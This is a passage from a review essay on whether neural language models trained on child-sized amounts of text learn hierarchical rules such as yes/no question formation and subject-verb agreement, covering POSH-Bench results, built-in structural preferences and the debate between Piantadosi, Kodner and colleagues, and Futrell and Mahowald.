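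In a second experiment the networks had to turn statements into questions. They trained on 10,870 real yes/no questions from CHILDES, each paired with its statement, and again learned to predict every word. On new questions from CHILDES they nearly always got the first word right, and the transformers got 87% of whole questions right. For constructed statements such as "a boy who is playing can try", the networks rarely produced the whole question correctly, and they began with the first auxiliary more often than with the main one. Ahuja and colleagues later found that transformers learn MOVE-MAIN from artificial data when trained to predict every word of the statement and the question, but Yedetore and colleagues' networks were trained that way and did not learn it.

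Much of the networks' behaviour depended on particular words. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually fronted the first one. For others, they fronted the same word whether it belonged to the main clause or the relative clause, and for still others they began with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. Frank and Mathis observed something similar in 2007, when their network did well with "must" and badly with "can". A child who learns the right rule has to overcome these word-specific patterns as well as MOVE-FIRST.

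Sentences in this speech average about five words, so they seldom have room for a clause inside the subject. This may explain the failure, because Qin and colleagues' networks learned MOVE-MAIN only if they also had to reproduce many statements with such a clause.

Yedetore and colleagues concluded that capturing the statistics of children's input is not enough to learn the rule, since their networks did so and still failed to learn it. They could not tell whether another general-purpose learner would succeed or whether only a learner with a preference for hierarchy would. They leaned towards the second possibility, arguing that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners available, so at least one of them would probably have used clear evidence for the rule if the speech had contained it.

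That argument applies to the words alone, and children have more than words. In 2024 Yedetore and Najoung Kim found that transformers generalised more hierarchically when their training included information about what sentences mean. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* lists this among several recent successes and notes that most of them rely on artificial sentences. If the meanings already mark who does what to whom, as they did for Fitz and Chang's network, some of the hierarchy may come from those meanings.

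### Questions at 10 to 100 million words

*A Unified Assessment* also introduced POSH-Bench (short for Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis), a test suite with its own training texts. Yang and colleagues built it because earlier studies had trained models on either 100 million words or at most 10 million, while children learn most of the disputed rules from an amount in between. The training sets contain 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller sets, about three quarters of the words come from conversation and film subtitles, and the rest from simple stories, books and Simple English Wikipedia.

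The researchers made two versions of each of the three smaller sizes. From one they removed every question whose subject contains a relative clause, along with the deciding sentences for another rule, about words like "himself". In the other they kept both kinds of sentence at their natural rates, and the questions made up 0.22% of all sentences. That is about seven times the rate Legate and Yang counted for Nina, partly because the filter was deliberately too broad and partly because the text includes books and subtitles. The researchers checked 1,000 likely candidates by hand and found no deciding question that the filter had missed.

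POSH-Bench has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine sentence types, three of them questions. In one question pair, a model chooses between "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The other types test where question words can come from, what "himself" and "herself" can refer to, and when "want to" can shrink to "wanna". The table gives the percentage of question pairs that each model got right. The transformers share GPT-2's design, and their scores are averages over three random seeds.

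| Words of training text | Transformer, deciding sentences removed | Transformer, deciding sentences kept | Transformer, Wikipedia | Five-word counts, deciding sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7 | 55.0 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| 30 million | 54.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| 50 million | 53.8 | 54.1 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 million | | 51.9 | 60.4 | |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can generalise at above-chance levels from only 10 million words, even without the deciding sentences, and that this challenges the idea that children's input is too poor to learn from without innate constraints. On questions, though, the transformer got 55.7% of the 1,500 pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With ten times as much text it scored 51.9%, which is not reliably different from guessing.

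A model that only counts five-word sequences scored 60.7% with the same 10 million words, higher than the transformer. Seven words separate "will" from "leave" in the example pair, so such a model cannot check that they belong together. Its score must come from local sequences, like the success of Reali and Christiansen's bigram model. When the deciding sentences were left in the text, it scored 51.5%. Changing about one sentence in 450 therefore moved its score by nine points, so scores in the fifties evidently depend on small chance differences in the text.

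The scores also give little evidence of whether the deciding sentences matter. Removing them made almost no difference to the transformers' scores, but a model that has not learned the rule even with the best evidence for it would not be expected to do worse without that evidence.

The evidence for learning from limited text is stronger for the other constructions. As the unfiltered text grew from 10 to 100 million words, the transformers' scores rose from 68% to 82% on where question words can come from, from 53% to 73% on "himself" and "herself", and from 65% to 92% on "wanna". They did not improve in this way on question formation. Yang and colleagues also write that child-like text was better than Wikipedia for learning questions, but in their results both transformers and LSTMs scored higher with Wikipedia at every size.

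The released GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, got 78.7% of the question pairs right, so the pairs can be learned from enough text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got between 96.8% and 99.8% on each of the three question types. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 which of the two sentences was grammatical, whereas for all the other models they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. GPT-5.4's result shows mainly that the pairs are sound.

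Children's scores are hard to compare with the models' scores. Yang and colleagues cite Crain and Nakayama's figures of 38% correct for children under about four and a half and 80% for older ones, but those children had to produce whole questions, which guessing would almost never get right, while the models only had to choose between two sentences. The wrong sentence in each POSH-Bench pair is the one that MOVE-FIRST predicts, and no child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment made that kind of error. Even the younger children would probably have done better on the POSH-Bench pairs than every model trained on a child-sized amount of text.

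### Building in a preference

General-purpose networks may need a push towards hierarchy. Yang and colleagues tried three ways to provide one, using a small transformer and the 10-million-word text that contains no deciding sentences.

One was to train the network first on strings of nested and interleaved brackets, for 2,000 steps, before it saw any English. Another, the tree-planted transformer, uses a parser's analysis of each training sentence to push the network's attention into line with the phrases. The last imitates a young child's short memory, an idea that goes back to Elman's finding that his network learned better if its memory started short. It adds a penalty for distance to the attention scores,

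$$\text{softmax}\left(q_i K^{\top} + r^{t}\, b_i\right), \qquad b_i = [-(i-1), \ldots, -1, 0]$$

where $q_i K^{\top}$ holds the ordinary scores that determine how much word $i$ draws on each word up to that point, $b_i$ holds the distances to those words as negative numbers, $t$ counts passes through the data and $r$ is 0.6. For a word ten places back, the penalty is 6 when $t = 1$, which divides that word's weight relative to the current word by about 400. When $t = 10$ the penalty is 0.06 and costs the word only about 6% of its weight. The network thus starts out attending to its immediate surroundings and gradually gains access to the rest.

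The tree-planted transformer did best on three general collections of minimal pairs, including BLiMP, followed by the short-memory network. On POSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. The tree-planted transformer did slightly better on questions and on "himself", while combining brackets with short memory helped with where question words can come from. No single preference helped on every test. The tree-planted transformer also needs a parser to supply correct phrases, as McCoy and colleagues' tree-based GRU did in 2020, whereas a child has to find those phrases without one.

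Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, took the preference more directly from linguistic theory. They generated strings of brackets and labels, without words, that encode how phrases combine, how a verb agrees with its subject and how a phrase moves to the front. They trained a model with about a billion weights on these strings for 500 steps and then on ordinary web text. Each of the 500 steps saved about 15 later ones, and the whole run needed 29% fewer steps to reach the same prediction error. The model scored 75.5% on BLiMP, against 75.8% for a model without this preparation. The built-in structure sped up learning but did not improve the model's grammar, at least on this test and with far more text than a child hears.

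### Agreement after speech to children

Mueller and Linzen found that 5 million words of speech to children prepared a network for question formation better than a much larger amount of Wikipedia text did. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for subject-verb agreement and for languages other than English. They trained transformers from scratch in English, French or German, either on 2.3 to 4.3 million words of speech to children or on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

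On CLAMS, the agreement suite built from Marvin and Linzen's templates, the models trained on Wikipedia scored higher in all three languages. Vocabulary might explain this, since the English noun "author" occurs 673 times in the Wikipedia text and twice in the speech. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new sentence pairs using only words that occur in both texts, some common and some rare. They also kept the verb fixed and changed the subject, as in "the resident awaits" and "the residents awaits", and compared the probability of the verb in the two sentences. The table gives the percentage correct for the models that predict the next word.

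| Training text and test | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children, CLAMS | 60 | 64 | 69 |
| Wikipedia, CLAMS | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| Speech to children, new pairs with its own range of words | 63 | 78 | 73 |
| Wikipedia, the same new pairs | 72 | 86 | 83 |

The models trained on Wikipedia scored 8 to 10 points higher than those trained on speech even on pairs chosen to suit the speech, and 12 to 21 points higher on pairs chosen to suit Wikipedia.

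Speech to small children is very repetitive. The English samples contain about one distinct word for every 200 words of speech, compared with one for every 40 words of Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues suggest that a network trained on repetitive text can rely on memorising particular words, while one trained on varied text must form general categories. To test this, they measured how well word frequencies predicted a model's preferences. Frequency tended to matter more in the weaker models, but the correlation was modest (−0.34) and could have arisen by chance. Sentence length may matter too. Sentences average six words in the English speech and 25 in the Wikipedia text, and a six-word sentence seldom has another noun between its subject and verb.

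These results do not contradict Mueller and Linzen's. Mueller and Linzen trained their networks further on thousands of questions and tested which rule they then adopted, whereas Padovani and colleagues tested what their networks had learned from the text alone. Speech to children, in which about 40% of sentences are questions, may make the main auxiliary easier to recognise in later training without teaching a network much about agreement.

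### The claim that models refute innate grammar

Meanwhile, linguists and psychologists were arguing about whether language models had already refuted Chomsky. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a manuscript that circulated in 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the success of large models undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" from Chomsky's school of generative linguistics. In the published chapter, Piantadosi (2024) says only that it undermines strong claims of this kind.

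Piantadosi argued that a learner doesn't need innate grammar, because the models learned grammar although their design imposes few constraints on what they can learn. He also argued that the models are themselves theories of language, built on graded quantities and memorised constructions, and that they are better theories than those of generative linguistics. He granted that current models need enormous amounts of text but expected methods for learning from small amounts to improve.

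Katzir (2023), a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied that models such as GPT-3 are not serious theories of human linguistic cognition, let alone better ones. In 2024 he, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla examined the claim about learning by testing Yedetore and colleagues' networks on sentences in which one question word serves two verbs, such as "Which report did you file without reading?" The networks, trained on about ten million words of speech to children, did hardly better than chance.

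### How much text

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), the longest of the replies, begins with the amount of text used to train GPT-3, about 300 billion words and word pieces. A child who hears ten million words a year would take 30,000 years to hear that much. Chomsky's puzzle was how children learn so much from so little, and a model that needs thousands of times as much does not explain how they do it.

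Kodner and colleagues were also sceptical of reports that small models do well, because the tests can be too easy. They found that in two thirds of BLiMP's agreement sentences, the subject is right next to the verb. The rest contain a distracting noun, but the first noun is always the subject, so AGREE-FIRST would get every pair right.

Later results on question formation have mostly supported them. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared studies, many of them entries to the BabyLM Challenge, that trained models on up to 100 million words. The best model scored 81% on BLiMP after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for people. Scores were much lower on rules that feature in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted the argument,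 but that the models' failures do not prove that innate grammar is necessary.

They also point out that "a child's input" has been interpreted loosely. Only about a tenth of the training text for the best entry of 2024 was speech to children. Most models are also trained on the same text between three and ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion, but the competition counts 100 million.

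Both sides accept that the gap in data exists. Piantadosi expected engineers to close it, while Kodner and colleagues doubted that they would try, since the field's progress had always come from using more text. Researchers have tried quite hard since 2023, but the gap has not closed on yes/no questions. Further experiments can settle this part of the disagreement.

### What a learner has to bring

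Kodner and colleagues also deny that neural networks are unconstrained learners, and the experiments on ambiguous data support this. They further argue, from the mathematics of learning, that no procedure can learn every computable language from every possible sample of it with reasonable amounts of time and data. A learner that succeeds quickly must therefore be choosing from a restricted set of candidate languages.

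Piantadosi had cited a result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that seems to contradict this, since their ideal learner can learn any computable language from examples. Kodner and colleagues reply that it can do so only if the examples come from a particular kind of random process and the learner carries out calculations that no computer can perform. They argue that if small models ever succeed, it will be because someone has built in the right restrictions, which they suggest would be a form of Universal Grammar.

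The mathematics requires only some restriction on the learner, which need not be specific to language. Perfors and colleagues' learner reached a grammar with phrases through a preference for short descriptions, which would work equally well for learning about anything else.

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reject both the view that we can learn nothing about language from models and the view that models make linguistic theory obsolete. The article drew many commentaries, which they answered in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). BBS is the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that language models count against the assumption that innate preferences must be absolute and specific to language, but not against innate preferences themselves.

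Bayes' rule clarifies the distinction between absolute and graded preferences. An absolute constraint gives a forbidden grammar a prior probability of zero, so no amount of data can make the learner adopt it. A graded preference might make MOVE-FIRST a thousand times less probable than MOVE-MAIN at the outset, but the learner would still adopt MOVE-FIRST if the data were more than a thousand times as probable under it. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the preferences of large networks are mostly graded, and that children's may be too.

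Two commentators, Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz (Heinz also co-wrote the 2023 reply), objected that every learner has absolute limits, since none can consider a language that no computer could describe. Futrell and Mahowald answer that these limits apply to all learners and so don't distinguish between them. They say that what large networks learn depends mostly on graded preferences within those limits.

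Their main example comes from question formation. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks mostly learned linear rules, while Ahuja and colleagues' transformers learned MOVE-MAIN from the same sentences under a different training objective. The example shows that a learner without built-in phrases can reach the hierarchical rule without seeing a question that decides between the two rules. But the sentences were artificial and included many centre-embedded statements to copy. Yedetore and colleagues used the same objective on speech to real children and got the opposite result.

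Critics also judge whether a learner resembles a child by whether it learns languages that no people speak, such as ones with rules that count words or reverse the order of every sentence. They argue that if a network learns these as readily as English, its success with English is not evidence about people. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in the study at the centre of this dispute, which Mahowald co-wrote, every invented language was harder for the networks than English. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an unnatural rule in an artificial variant of Italian about as fast and as well as the real rule. A learner that can acquire MOVE-FIRST from clear evidence, as McCoy and colleagues' tree-based networks could, may still have a preference against it.

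### What counts as an explanation

Even if researchers agreed completely about data and preferences, they could still dispute whether a network that behaves like a speaker explains anything. Kodner and colleagues borrow a comparison with two clocks that look the same and keep the same time, although one is digital and the other mechanical, so knowing how one works does not explain the other. They add that engineers understand how aeroplanes fly, but this does not explain how birds fly, since birds do not burn jet fuel. A network that answers as people do may work nothing like them inside, and if nobody understands how it works, using it to explain people replaces one unexplained system with another.

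On this view, a network's errors are more informative than its successes because they can show that it works differently from a child. Children say "feeled" for "felt" in about 5% to 10% of cases and almost never make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged" by analogy with "sang". In forty years of research, networks that learn English past tenses have not reproduced that imbalance. For question formation, the corresponding errors are children's doubled auxiliaries, and Lewis and Elman's small network did show a tendency towards those.

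Futrell and Mahowald accept that giving the same answers as people does not prove that a model works the way people do, and that models do not replace linguistic theory. They treat models as something to experiment on. They compare this to dolphin scientists being able to examine the inside of a shark. Dolphins find prey by echoes and sharks sense electric fields, so the scientists would learn a great deal about hunting, including which of their assumptions were true only of dolphins. Some models also have fully public training text and weights, so researchers can remove a kind of sentence or switch off an attention head and see what changes, which they cannot do with children. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, goes further and objects to judging models by how well they fit any one theory of grammar.

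If a network learned MOVE-MAIN from ten million words of ordinary speech to children, Futrell and Mahowald would count that as strong evidence about which preferences are sufficient to learn the rule, and they say that a lasting failure would be informative too. Kodner and colleagues would take a success to show that the network had the right restrictions built in. They would consider it relevant to children only if there were separate reasons to think that children learn in a similar way.
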